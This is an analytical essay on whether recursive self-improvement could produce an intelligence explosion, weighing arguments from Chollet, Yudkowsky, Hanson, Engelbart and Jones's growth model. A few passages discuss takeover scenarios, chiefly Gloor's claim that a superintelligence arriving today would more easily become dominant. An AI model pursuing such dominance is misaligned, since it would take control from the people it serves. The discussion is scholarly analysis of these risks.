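Chollet thinks individuals solve only fairly narrow problems, and that civilisation solves the larger ones through a network of brains, books, computers, the internet and institutions. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he describes science as an artificial problem-solving system that is already superhuman. He argues that no individual could build a human-level AI, so if one appears, civilisation will have built it. He concludes that such an AI could build a better one by itself "no more than any of us can".

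The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar argument in the *New Yorker* in 2021. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes his target as the idea of programs that design better and better versions of themselves without end. Chiang holds that recursive self-improvement is real but happens across a whole civilisation, not inside one mind. De Vries, who mostly agrees, traces this view in *Until Its Time Comes* to Bernard of Chartres and the medieval image of standing on the shoulders of giants. It fits the history of scholarship, in which each generation started from what the previous one had written down, and no scholar gained a better brain by thinking.

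Yudkowsky replies, first, that a civilisation makes poor use of its brains. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four strong players. People can share their thoughts only through speech and writing, which are slow, so a thousand brains are much less than a thousand times as good as one. Second, he argues that an AI could have built-in tools, with a far faster connection to them than a person has through a keyboard. He adds that evolution did not prepare people to design AI, whereas a machine could specialise in it.

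The chess game is weak evidence about engineering. Choosing a chess move can't be divided into parts, so extra players mostly add noise. Kasparov could not have designed a microprocessor alone, but a large team can split up that work. Whether one machine could outperform a research community depends on whether AI research is more like choosing a chess move or designing a microprocessor.

But the explosion argument doesn't depend on a single machine working alone. Chollet and Chiang compare a single AI with a single person, and a single AI may well be as helpless as they say. A million copies of it, each working on a different part of the problem and sharing the results, would be something like a civilisation. If recursive improvement happens at the level of civilisations, it could happen among the copies too.

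Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, agree with Chollet that intelligence is social and that a lone machine raising itself to godlike power is almost certainly the wrong picture, but they still predict an explosion. They argue that each earlier explosion came from a new way of joining minds together, not from better individual brains. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of the social group. Language let people build a cumulative culture, passing on knowledge and adding to it until later generations had more than anyone could invent alone. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts had no idea what the accounting system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next explosion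 to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which can already copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results.

Their evidence from current AI supports both sides. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, often produce something like a debate between several speakers. When the researchers encouraged these conversations, the models did better on hard problems, which supports the view that good reasoning is social. But a single model produced all the speakers, which is roughly what Chollet thinks one mind can't do.

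Even if most human intelligence lies outside the brain, that doesn't settle how fast the whole system will grow. Chollet shares this premise with Evans and colleagues but draws the opposite conclusion from it.

### Lions, chimpanzees and people

In 2017 a small group of writers on AI debated a similar question, starting from the remark that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. In *Tool use and intelligence*, Baumann objects that a person without technology rules the Earth no more than a lion does, and that the advantage comes from weapons, which took thousands of years of cultural evolution to develop.

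Lukas Gloor, the other participant in the conversation, replied that a lion could not have used the weapons. He argued that a species must be above some threshold of innate ability to gain the benefits of culture, and that people are above it while lions and chimpanzees are not. He suggested that self-improving AI might have a similar threshold.

Baumann saw the threshold differently, arguing that people have an advantage over lions because billions of people, living and dead, have built tools for human hands and minds, while nobody has done so for lions. He thought that a world full of tools for lions, or at least for chimpanzees or elephants, was physically possible, if not plausible. Gloor asked what a tool for the less intelligent would look like, since the purpose of cognitive ability is to make the most of useful objects. Baumann answered that elephants have bigger brains than people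 and use branches to scratch themselves, so brains must have other purposes as well. Gloor was more convincing about chimpanzees, which he said wouldn't get very far even if society devoted itself to educating them.

A person without culture achieves little, and so does a chimpanzee with it. If ability is something like the product of brains and tools, then neither alone explains why people got ahead of lions, just as neither length nor width alone determines the area of a field.

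More importantly for AI, Gloor also thought that tools increase the advantage of being more intelligent, and not necessarily in proportion. If tools simply multiply ability, someone 10% more intelligent than a rival is 10% more capable both in the Stone Age and today. But suppose ability is the level of tools raised to the power of intelligence, and the rival's intelligence is 1. The same 10% advantage then makes a person about 26% more capable with tools at level 10, and about twice as capable with tools at level 1,000. Gloor proposed no formula, but his claim is closer to the second case. He said that a superintelligence in the Stone Age would probably run out of electricity before achieving anything, and that one arriving today would have a much better chance of becoming dominant. It follows that a rapid takeover by AI becomes more likely as technology advances.

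He also gave an example that goes the other way. The best poker players had a smaller advantage over average ones than five years earlier, even though everyone had better software for studying the game. Training sites had spread the known tricks, and there was less left to discover. Gloor explained that people have nearly finished exploring poker, which is a narrow game, but not the world. This seems right, and it implies that tools make intelligence more valuable where much remains to be discovered, but less valuable once people have used them to find most of it. Much probably remains to be discovered in AI research, though poker players may once have thought the same about poker.

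Vinding, in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, rejects the choice between tools and intelligence. He argues that people needed upright walking, vocal cords and skilled hands as well as a brain that could acquire culture. A clever head without arms or legs would understand the danger from a lion better but could not escape it. He describes intelligence as a collection of tools, and says it is "tools all the way down". But if everything is a tool, the claim that people succeed because of tools is true by definition and is not relevant to whether machines could replace the brain.

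His objection to a single threshold is more useful. People's mental abilities vary along many dimensions, so a mathematical genius can have poor social skills, and machines may pass people on some dimensions decades before others. Baumann expected the same and inferred that there would be no sudden leap. But an explosion would require machines to be good at the skills AI research takes, not superior at everything, and it is unclear how much of AI research depends on common sense or social skill.

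Vinding also disputes Gloor's prediction about takeover because, in an advanced society, an AI's opponents have better tools too, the AI has more technology to master, and people have had longer to learn what AI can do and how to counter it. Baumann added that an AI can easily read an encyclopedia but can't so easily acquire unwritten knowledge or use tools that need a body. These objections make Gloor's conclusion uncertain, but they don't refute his main point that the tools Chollet cites as proof that brains matter little may be the reason a better brain would now matter a great deal.

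### Intel and the loop that already exists

The software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam gave a concrete example of this argument in 2010, which Vinding quotes. Intel uses large teams of people and computers to design microprocessors. Faster chips make the design computers more powerful, so they can run more sophisticated simulations and take over more of the work from the hundreds of engineers on each chip. This produces a faster chip, and the process repeats. Intel is therefore a superhuman intelligence that improves itself, yet it has not exploded. Naam observes that Intel's and Google's growth slowed as they got larger.

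In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam and George Dvorsky, a science journalist, agree that machines could surpass people. Naam rejects the idea that the machines would then become infinitely intelligent, and Dvorsky doesn't expect that either.

The Intel example is good evidence that a feedback loop can run for decades without exploding, but weaker evidence about the speed of improvement. Naam measures Google's growth by revenue, staff and servers. A company's revenue growth slows once it has sold to most of its possible customers, regardless of its engineers' abilities. Intel's chips are a better measure, and they improved exponentially for decades. But each new chip, like the calculator, sped up only part of the work, and defenders of the explosion argument would expect steady growth from such a loop.

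Yudkowsky makes a more general reply to Chollet, who says that the world is full of self-improving systems, such as robots that build better robots, empires that conquer the means of further conquest, and investors who reinvest their profits. Yudkowsky agrees, if "self-improving" means only that a process feeds back into itself. But he argues that a nuclear weapon is also a feedback loop, and it isn't safe just because other feedback loops have been harmless. He calls the mistake of assuming otherwise "precedented, therefore harmless", and compares it to not worrying about a supernova because society already copes with hydrogen bombs.

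He is right that knowing a loop exists tells us little unless we also know its speed. A generation takes years for microprocessors, decades for scientists, and perhaps weeks for software that improves software. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes a proof that growth can head for infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time taken to go once around the loop, falls rapidly towards zero. Training a large model and building the computers to train it on both take time, so anyone on his side who predicts that kind of growth has to explain how those delays would disappear.

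### People as one part of a network

Vinding uses the Intel example to support a network model of progress, in which people are one part of a large web of tools that also includes mines, power plants, scientific instruments, factories and software, and each part limits the others. Machines have long been taking over more of the work, and in this model progress continues at roughly its usual pace as they take over the rest. In the alternative, which might be called the brain-bottleneck model, human thinking is by far the main limit on technology, so machines that think better would greatly speed up progress, and the economy might double within months or weeks.

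Vinding prefers the network model. He notes that computers already make calculations and drawings that no person could, and that engineers in almost every field depend on them. Even a company like Intel is a tiny part of the world economy and could not function without the rest of it. He argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly began to write better software, hardware production and energy would soon limit them. On his view, whether intelligence can explode then depends on whether the economy can. He compares intelligence to a country's GDP, which is also a single number that sums up countless abilities, and nobody expects GDP to explode when it reaches a certain level.

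Every part of such a network is necessary, but a necessary part isn't always the one that limits growth. If combustion engines had vanished in 1950, the economy would have shrunk until people built them again. This doesn't show that engines limited its growth, just as a car needs oil to run but doesn't go faster with more of it. To choose between the models, one has to know what happens when a single part improves enormously while the others stay the same, and removing parts in a thought experiment doesn't show that.

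We also can't infer from the past what would happen if human brains changed substantially, because they have stayed nearly the same throughout.

### Linear progress and friction

Chollet also claims that recursively improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice, because no real system follows the equation *X*(*t* + 1) = *a* × *X*(*t*) with *a* greater than 1. Yudkowsky replies that world GDP is an obvious counterexample. The economy has grown by a few per cent a year for generations, which fits the equation with *a* at about 1.03. Chollet's own example of investing fits it too.

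The claim is false as a general law, but Chollet's narrower version about science is much better. In the AI Podcast Clips excerpt, he says that science consumes exponentially more resources and produces linear progress. People who call scientific progress exponential are usually counting papers and patents, which measure the number of scientists rather than how much they discover. He cites work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the importance of major discoveries over the past century or more and found that the ratings per decade were roughly flat in every field. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has been linear, so the two disagree less about the facts than the tone of the reply suggests.

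Flat ratings are also hard to interpret, because importance has no natural unit. If physicists judge each discovery against what people knew at the time, the ratings could stay flat while the field grew at almost any rate.

Chollet attributes the linear trend to what he calls exponential friction. He imagines a device that measures its own acceleration and increases its engine's thrust in proportion. In a vacuum with no speed limit, it would accelerate without limit. In air, drag would soon hold it to a top speed, and even without air it couldn't exceed the speed of light. Yudkowsky replies to arguments of this type that a bounded process can still be dangerous, as a supernova is even though its heat is finite. Chollet also gives no reason to think that civilisation is already near its own top speed.

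He does list the kinds of friction that slow science down, and it helps to take them separately:

- New researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. Software that can be copied would largely avoid this.
- Larger communities spend more time communicating. Ten researchers form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Machines could exchange information much faster than people, but they would still have to coordinate.
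- Researchers have already run the cheap experiments, and the remaining ones need more expensive equipment. Machines would face this too.
- Researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Machines would face this as well, and it might get worse if they worked faster.

Yudkowsky blames the slow progress of recent science mostly on human bureaucracies, and would expect a single unified agent to avoid the slowdown. But if Chollet is right that ideas become exponentially harder to find, such an agent would still face most of it. Both causes probably contribute, and we can't tell from the argument how much is due to each.

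In a passage quoted by the essayist Gwern, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, which is "not escape velocity". The calculation is inconsistent, because it assumes that a team of intelligence 1 can build only a mind of intelligence 1, when that team has just built one of intelligence 2. If the scale is based on what the team actually built, the AI can solve a problem twice as hard as the team did, so its successor has an intelligence of about 2.8. The next two reach 3.4 and 3.7, and the series never passes 4. Naam's conclusion still holds, as long as each generation has the same time and resources as the last. But the square is only an analogy, and the answer could be different if difficulty rose more slowly and the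 number of machine researchers grew.

Friction of this kind still allows very fast linear progress. Suppose each doubling of research effort adds one unit of progress. If effort doubles every twenty years, science advances by five units a century. If machine researchers allow effort to double every year, it advances by a hundred units a century, but progress is still linear.

He also suggests that society adjusts its spending on science to keep progress steady. When investment falls, easier discoveries remain available, and someone makes them. If so, the steady pace depends partly on how much people choose to spend, and a sudden fall in the cost of research could change it.

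### Whether better brains would change anything

Chollet's conclusion depends on his claim that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky calls this startling and asks whether AI would really advance no faster if its researchers could think a thousand times as fast. He also asks what it would mean for the environment to be the only limit. If people had already taken every opportunity that today's technology offers, they would have nothing left to invent. If opportunities instead open up one after another, a faster mind could take them sooner.

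Chollet can answer that some of those opportunities open only after someone has built a factory or finished an experiment. Yudkowsky hopes that intelligent agents would get around such obstacles, and he points to the world economy, which kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. But people took centuries to get around those obstacles, which is better evidence for continued growth than for an explosion.

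The first three steps of the argument are true in a modest form. Minds need an environment, most of what people can do depends on tools and culture, and civilisation does improve itself. None of this limits how fast a civilisation that included machine researchers could improve. The fourth step is wrong about self-improving systems in general but may be right about science. The last step is a prediction that holds only if machine researchers meet about as much friction as human ones have, and if thinking is a small enough part of research that much faster thinking would make little difference.

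## The view that tools for thought can compound

Both sides of the argument so far treat the brain as fixed and disagree about how much that matters. A third view is that well-designed tools could improve people's thinking enough to speed up the invention of still better tools. Human ability with tools could then accelerate without changes to the brain, and people would still do the thinking.

### Engelbart's programme

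The engineer Douglas Engelbart worked on this idea for most of his life. *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, a biographical article, traces it to the end of the Second World War, when he was looking after radar and sonar as a Navy technician and read Vannevar Bush's magazine article "As We May Think". At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), he turned the idea into a research plan. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, argued that anyone who gets by in a modern society is already "augmented". A person with the same senses, brain and muscles, but from a culture without cars or offices, could not drive through traffic, request a library book or call a committee meeting. Engelbart sorted what that person lacks into four "augmentation means":

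- Artifacts are the physical objects that people use to handle materials and symbols.
- Language is the set of concepts into which someone divides the world, with the symbols attached to them.
- Methodology covers the methods, procedures and strategies for solving problems.
- Training brings a person's skill with the other three to the point where they actually work.

A computer is an artifact, so it directly changes only one of the four. This fits the case of the students who were given word processors and mostly corrected their spelling. They had the new artifact but not the methods or training.

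Engelbart's main example is an imaginary writing machine, a typewriter that prints in specially coded ink. The writer passes a pen-like reader over any line of an old draft, and the machine types that line again in the new one. This saves some typing, but Engelbart cared more about the further effects. If rearranging a draft is easy, a writer can put down thoughts in any order and sort them out later. That makes it practical to follow more complicated trains of thought and to keep files that feed into current work, which in turn allow more elaborate methods. A small change to a basic skill can therefore change the more complex skills that build on it, and new complex skills can make use of basic abilities that had no use before.

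Engelbart based this view on a theory of intelligence. He imagined taking a computer apart to find the source of its cleverness, going down through program statements, machine commands, logic circuits and transistors to the physics of particles. Since no single layer contains it, he concluded that intelligence comes mainly from organisation, the way simple processes combine into complex ones. If that is also true of a person working with tools, reorganising the parts outside the head could make the whole more intelligent without changing the brain.

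Engelbart expected the market to improve tools for thought slowly, because people change their habits a little at a time and buy equipment that suits the habits they have. He thought a research group could go faster by redesigning tools, methods and training together. His report also recommended a "regenerative" strategy, in which the group would first use its new tools to develop more tools. Computer programming was a natural place to start, since better programmers could build a better system for programmers. He later called this strategy bootstrapping.

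### What the laboratory built

Engelbart got his laboratory at SRI. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction*, Charles Irby, who worked there for seven years, credits the group with the mouse, multiple windows, editing across windows, and text combined with graphics. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated a system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Most of these features took decades to reach ordinary offices.

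In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and his team dispersed. In a talk for the *Engelbart Colloquium at Stanford University*, he recalled being fired, or allowed to continue only under someone else, with no raises and instructions to stay out of trouble. He carried on because he thought each year sooner that the world adopted bootstrapping would make an enormous difference. He was still making the case thirty years later, when he complained in *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (Engelbart, 2002) that investors in innovation were short-sighted and put their money into the wrong things.

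The computer industry adopted his artifacts but mostly left out the rest of his plan. It sold the mouse to people without the training he had planned for them, and few organisations ever tried to redesign their tools and working methods together. His failure is therefore only a partial test of the strategy.

### Vinge's second route

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took the idea further in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He thought it could come from a machine working alone, but also that it might come from computer networks together with their users, from people connected closely enough to a computer, or from people whose brains biologists had improved. He called the route through people and computers intelligence amplification, and thought it would probably be easier than pure AI. Evolution has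 already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain, so engineers could build on it without first having to understand how it works.

Vinge also remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. This claim about aided ability is plausible, but an explosion specifically requires the workstation to make that person much better at inventing the next workstation.

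### Hanson's UberTool

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used Engelbart's career to challenge the idea that a small project could set off an explosion. He and Yudkowsky were debating on a blog they shared, and their posts were later collected by MIRI: Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is their word for a very fast takeoff.)

Hanson says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. For example, lathes aid steam engines if engineers use lathes to make better steam engines. Tools can form a cycle in which A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. When the cycle is short and the aid is strong, all the tools in it can improve together quickly. These bursts usually end soon, and Hanson counts at most three in human history that lasted long enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

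He then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist with a proposal from a company called UberTool. The company says it has found a set of tools that aid one another unusually well. It will sell a few minor patents but keep the important improvements secret and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will reveal itself only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The possible profit is so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify investing. He asks what would persuade the investor that there was a tiny chance.

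Yudkowsky answered that the invention would have to be on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and that farming set too low a standard. He would also be suspicious if the people behind an UberTool talked about discounted cash flows, since people who really believed in such a plan would not do that.

Hanson points out that Engelbart came closer to this plan than anyone else he knew of. Engelbart recognised early that computers were the most powerful invention of the century and unusually good at improving one another. He knew in detail what the tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for years. Yet the team displaced nobody, and Hanson's post *Friendly Teams* adds that its tools did not seem to make it radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson doubts that a trip through time to see modern software would have helped much, because useful tools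 depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones build up slowly in a large community of makers and users. He asks why, if the UberTool story is so implausible, anyone should believe it when the team consists of AI minds.

Engelbart's group is weaker evidence than it seems. Hanson gives no measurements of how productive the group was at making tools, and because it lost most of its funding, it is hard to tell how much its tools could have helped it. Hanson's point about small insights is stronger, and it doesn't depend on what happened at SRI. It implies that a brilliant plan for a set of tools is only a small part of the work of making them.

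UberTool also combines the claim that a set of tools can make its own improvement accelerate with the claim that one company can keep the gains. Hanson argues elsewhere in the debate that farming and industry gave no single group a decisive lead, because information about how to do them leaked to competitors. Tools could therefore compound strongly without making anyone ruler of the world.

### Why a mouse was not enough

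Yudkowsky's first reaction was "What on Earth? With a *mouse?*" After reading the beginning of Engelbart's report, he took the comparison more seriously and replied in a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He agreed that the plan could not have worked, but for reasons he thought would not apply to AI.

Yudkowsky's main reason is that Engelbart's tools left the brain unchanged. He arranges the causes of human achievement in levels. Evolution produced the brain, the brain's algorithms do the thinking, methods such as science direct the thinking, the thinking produces knowledge, and people apply the knowledge to particular problems. A change at an early level affects every level after it. A mouse helps with the problems, and perhaps a little with the methods. Yudkowsky says things would have been very different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

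He thinks Engelbart missed this because most mental work is hidden from the person doing it. Anyone can say the word "apple", and most people can picture an apple upside down, but nobody can observe how their visual cortex produces the picture. Engelbart concentrated on symbols, which people can see and move around. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing was fighting the typewriter, a word processor he expected to bring a 20% improvement would bring only 2%, because it cannot help with finding a good argument.

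Engelbart could answer that this counts only the time saved on typing. He meant his writing machine to change how people compose and, as a result, how well they think. There is little evidence on this. Yudkowsky mentions an older science-fiction author who went back to a typewriter because the word processor tempted him to polish too much, but admits that nobody had trained the author as Engelbart intended.

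Training has limits too. Engelbart pictured how someone like himself would use a computer, but his tools couldn't make other people as capable as he was. Yudkowsky illustrates what happens instead with the shutdown menu of Windows Vista. Forty-three people at Microsoft had some input into it, and over a year of discussion produced a few hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu.

The remaining reason is that the group is small compared with the world it depends on. A software company buys its chips and electricity from others and takes most of its ideas from outside. If it makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up the whole by 0.5%. Yudkowsky also imagines a team whose tools make it 50% more productive, which leads to a further 10% gain and then a further 1%. Together, these gains compound to about 67%, which is excellent for a company but far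 too little to overtake a world with a thousand times as many brains.

This last reason applies only to UberTool's plan to keep everything in-house. If everybody has the tools, all the world's progress is inside the loop and the 1% becomes 100%. But the brain would still do its hidden work, so that is the more serious objection to the view that tools for thought can compound.

### Feeding back a 10% gain

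Before that post, Yudkowsky had suggested that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage on various sorts of problems, some of which involve computers. Hanson used an office worker as the example of such a user, which illustrates what "insufficiently recursive" means.

Suppose a new tool makes the worker 10% more productive, and part of the worker's job is improving the tool. Let *f* be the size of each gain as a fraction of the one before. If *f* is 0.1, the first 10% leads to improvements worth another 1%, those lead to another 0.1%, and so on. The total *S* is a geometric series:

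*S* = 10% + 10% × *f* + 10% × *f*² + 10% × *f*³ + …

Multiplying both sides by *f* gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting that from the original leaves *S* × (1 − *f*) = 10%, so *S* = 10% ÷ (1 − *f*), as long as *f* is below 1.

| *f* | Total gain from the first 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 1,000% |
| 1 | Another 10% every round, without limit |
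| 1.1 | Each gain 10% larger than the last, without limit |

The table adds the gains together. Multiplying them makes the totals somewhat larger, but they are still finite whenever *f* is below 1. For intelligence to grow without limit, each gain must lead to another at least as large, so a 10% gain must lead to at least another 10%, and so on.

The fraction *f* corresponds to *k* in the Chicago reactor. Yudkowsky's post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* stresses that the threshold is sharp, since a pile with a *k* of 0.9994 behaves completely differently from one with a *k* of 1.0006. In the worker's case, the total gain would level off at about 1,667 times the first gain if *f* were 0.9994, but would grow without limit if *f* were 1.0006.

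Yudkowsky gives an example from software. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on itself. Suppose this makes it 20% faster, and it uses the time saved to look for more improvements. The total gain rises from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and levels off at 25%, which is the same series with an *f* of 0.2. The compiler does improve itself, but all the later rounds together add only five percentage points to the first gain.

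A program can change its own methods and still stop improving. In the 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, which worked by rules of thumb, including rules for inventing and changing rules, and could change those too. It designed fleets for the war game Traveller and became champion without having played a human before. Yudkowsky calls it more recursive than either people or natural selection. But its improvements did not lead to enough new ones, even with Lenat removing bad rules, and it eventually stopped making progress. Eurisko had access to everything that mattered in its own design but was not intelligent enough to use that access. Being able to rewrite one's own thinking is therefore not enough, which is a problem for explaining Engelbart's failure only by his lack of access to the brain.

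### Is 10% far too low?

Hanson found the figure incredible. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one without them in 1950, "even at the task of creating better computer tools".

He is surely right about the first part, but it doesn't matter much, because a bigger first gain raises the total in proportion without changing the threshold. If a computer makes the worker eleven times as productive, a gain of 1,000%, and *f* is 0.1, the total gain is 1,111% and the process still stops. Yudkowsky replied in roughly this way. He agreed that computers help enormously with some tasks, such as difficult integrals, but said that only gains that go into making better tools count, and that office work mostly doesn't contribute to that. Some programmers still preferred Emacs, a text editor from the 1970s, and he doubted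 that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

The second part of Hanson's question is harder to dismiss, because it is about *f*. Yudkowsky chose examples that favor his case, such as the mouse, which computer science can do without. Chip designers, however, do need computers to do their work.

A test of this came up later in the debate, when Yudkowsky asked in *Sustained Strong Recursion* what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers ten years out of date, or could borrow some from ten years ahead. He guessed that the doubling time for computing power would change only slightly, from eighteen months to nineteen with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones. He invited anyone from Intel to correct him, and a former employee commenting as Jed did. Jed, who had spent two years in manufacturing process development, said that progress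 there rose almost in proportion to computing power, because so much depended on simulation and data analysis. He estimated that with computers from ten years ahead, engineers could get through a design cycle hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he had had no idea that the work relied so heavily on simulating physics.

Jed's estimate is one person's informed guess, and he was careful about its limits. The number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and developing a new process takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which would go no faster. Designing chips hundreds of times more often without adding transistors would also make little business sense. So the feedback is strong in design but much weaker in manufacturing, as it was for the calculator. It is still far stronger than Yudkowsky had assumed, and it works through ordinary computers,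 without any change to the engineers' brains.

### Gains that last

The series also assumes, in Yudkowsky's favour, that each gain helps to produce the next one and then contributes nothing more. This is true of a neutron, which is gone once it has split an atom. It is roughly true of the compiler, which soon runs out of things to optimise. But a good text editor keeps saving its users time every year.

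Yudkowsky himself uses a comparison that allows for this. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Total earnings now rise by $100,500 a year, which is still linear growth. Growth becomes exponential only if the investor keeps reinvesting interest in more bonds. With 5% interest and 80% of it reinvested, the investment grows by 4% a year and doubles in about 18 years. The example has no threshold. Reinvesting even 0.1% of the interest would produce exponential growth, though it would take so long to notice that any stronger process would far outpace it.

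Yudkowsky compares Engelbart to someone who bought a few bonds at a low interest rate and couldn't buy many more with the payments. If lasting gains are the better comparison, the low rate explains why Engelbart did not pull ahead of the rest of the world, but it does not show that tools for thought can't compound. Their gains could compound at 2% a year and still be too slow to notice in the history of one laboratory.

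The better comparison depends on whether improvements get harder to find. If an hour saved always produces the same proportional improvement, tools compound like bonds. If each improvement uses up an easy opportunity and leaves a harder one, the same saved hour produces less every year, and growth slows and may stop. The mouse is little evidence either way, since it shows only how one invention fed back into one field.

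Hanson also objected to reserving the word "recursive" for changes to the mind. Many inventions, he said, let people deliberately change something they previously had to take as given, and each opens up new ways to improve everything else. Later writers have come closer to his usage. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies "recursive self-improvement" even to cases where people still do almost all the work. By that definition, Engelbart's laboratory was an example of recursive self-improvement, though a slow one.

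### Whether computing became the UberTool

Some readers of the debate thought that Hanson had asked about the wrong team, and that the UberTool had arrived in the form of computing as a whole. Engelbart's group was a tiny fraction of the world's computer scientists, so it would have been odd if it had made most of the progress. The internet and search engines now extend almost everyone's thinking, and nobody could arrange two billion transistors on a chip without using an earlier chip. One reader concluded that humanity as a whole, connected by the internet, had already gone "critical".

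Tim Tyler, who argued for this position most persistently, objected to looking for the feedback inside a single company. Intel's processors help its own engineers, but also the people who write Intel's software, build its monitors and answer its engineers' questions online. Naam's example of Intel as a self-improving superhuman intelligence is a narrower version of the same idea. Tyler also suggested that a person could raise her IQ score by photographing the test with her phone, sending it to a team of professional test-solvers in India, and handing in their answers within twenty minutes. Another reader objected that this compares one person with a team. Tyler's point was that people now do most of their thinking with this kind of help from others.

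Yudkowsky replied that humanity is exploding relative to the rest of the biosphere, but that the word "explosion" should be kept for things that go very fast relative to the speaker, because otherwise it becomes too easy to assume that a superintelligence would be more of the same. A reader answered that an explosion defined this way would always be about a dozen doublings in the future for anyone taking part in it, like the end of a rainbow. Augmentation might be like this. If tools sped up everyone's thinking together, people could find each year fairly normal, even if their grandparents would have found it incomprehensible.

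Yudkowsky's restriction makes sense if the question is whether a machine could outpace people, but it only changes what we call the process if the question is whether people with tools are already accelerating. The readers' best evidence is that each generation of chips depends on the one before, which proves that the tools are necessary but not that progress is speeding up. According to Jed, Intel's design cycles had stayed about the same length while its chips became hundreds of times more complex. The engineers had used nearly all their extra computing power to keep up with the extra difficulty.

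## One growth equation for people with tools and for machines

Growth economists have an equation for the situation Intel's engineers faced, in which research effort rises and so does the difficulty of the next improvement. People on all sides of the dispute over tools and machines have mostly argued in words, but their positions can be expressed fairly well as different values for a few quantities in this equation.

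### Jones's equation

The equation comes from Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. Several growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow at a faster rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this. He changed the model so that long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows, not on how large it is. With ^ meaning "to the power of", the central equation is:

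d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology, and d*A*/d*t* is how much it rises per year.
- *L* is research labour, the number of people doing research.
- λ (lambda) measures the loss from crowding. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. They usually make less, because some of them duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.75, doubling their number makes progress about 1.68 times as fast.
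- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

If β is 0, a fixed team improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, so a machine that starts at 100 goes to 110, 120 and 130. If β is 2, the amount added each year shrinks, and it has halved by the time technology has doubled. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains that earlier discoveries help researchers add to technology when β is below 1 and hinder them when it is above 1.

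Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ × *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β. The numerator is research effort and the denominator is accumulated difficulty, so the growth rate rises when effort increases faster than difficulty and falls when effort increases more slowly.

### When people do the research

With a fixed number of researchers, the top of the fraction stays the same while the bottom grows. If technology starts at *A*₀ and initially grows at a rate *g*, the solution is *A* = *A*₀ × (1 + β*gt*)^(1/β). After a long time, this rises roughly as *t*^(1/β), which is slower than any exponential. The table shows how many times better technology becomes if it initially grows at 2% a year.

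| β | Shape of growth in the long run | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exponential | 7.4 times | 485 million times |
| 0.5 | Square of time | 4 times | 121 times |
| 1 | Linear | 3 times | 21 times |
| 3 | Cube root of time | 1.9 times | 3.9 times |

The outcome is worse if the research workforce shrinks. In what Jones calls the "Empty Planet" scenario, technology approaches a ceiling while the population dies out. If λ and β are both 1 and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, technology that starts out growing at 2% a year never more than triples.

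A growing research workforce can keep up with the rising difficulty of research. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, the top of the fraction grows at λ*n*. Technology's growth rate settles at λ*n*/β, where the top and bottom grow equally fast, so technology grows exponentially. With λ = 0.75 and 4% more researchers every year, technology grows by 6% a year if β is 0.5 and by 3% if β is 1.

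The ratio λ/β is the returns ratio, *r*. It is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, so the long-run growth rate is *r* × *n*. Chollet's claim that science uses exponentially more resources and produces linear progress fits this equation if he counts progress in doublings of technology, because exponentially growing effort produces a steady number of doublings per decade. Yudkowsky can call the same history exponential by measuring *A* itself.

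Better researchers can't easily take the place of more researchers. Jones supposes that each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive. If everyone gets twenty years, researchers are more productive by a fixed multiple, and education adds no further growth. For their quality to grow exponentially, someone whose parents know twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour, and Jones knows of essentially no evidence for that.

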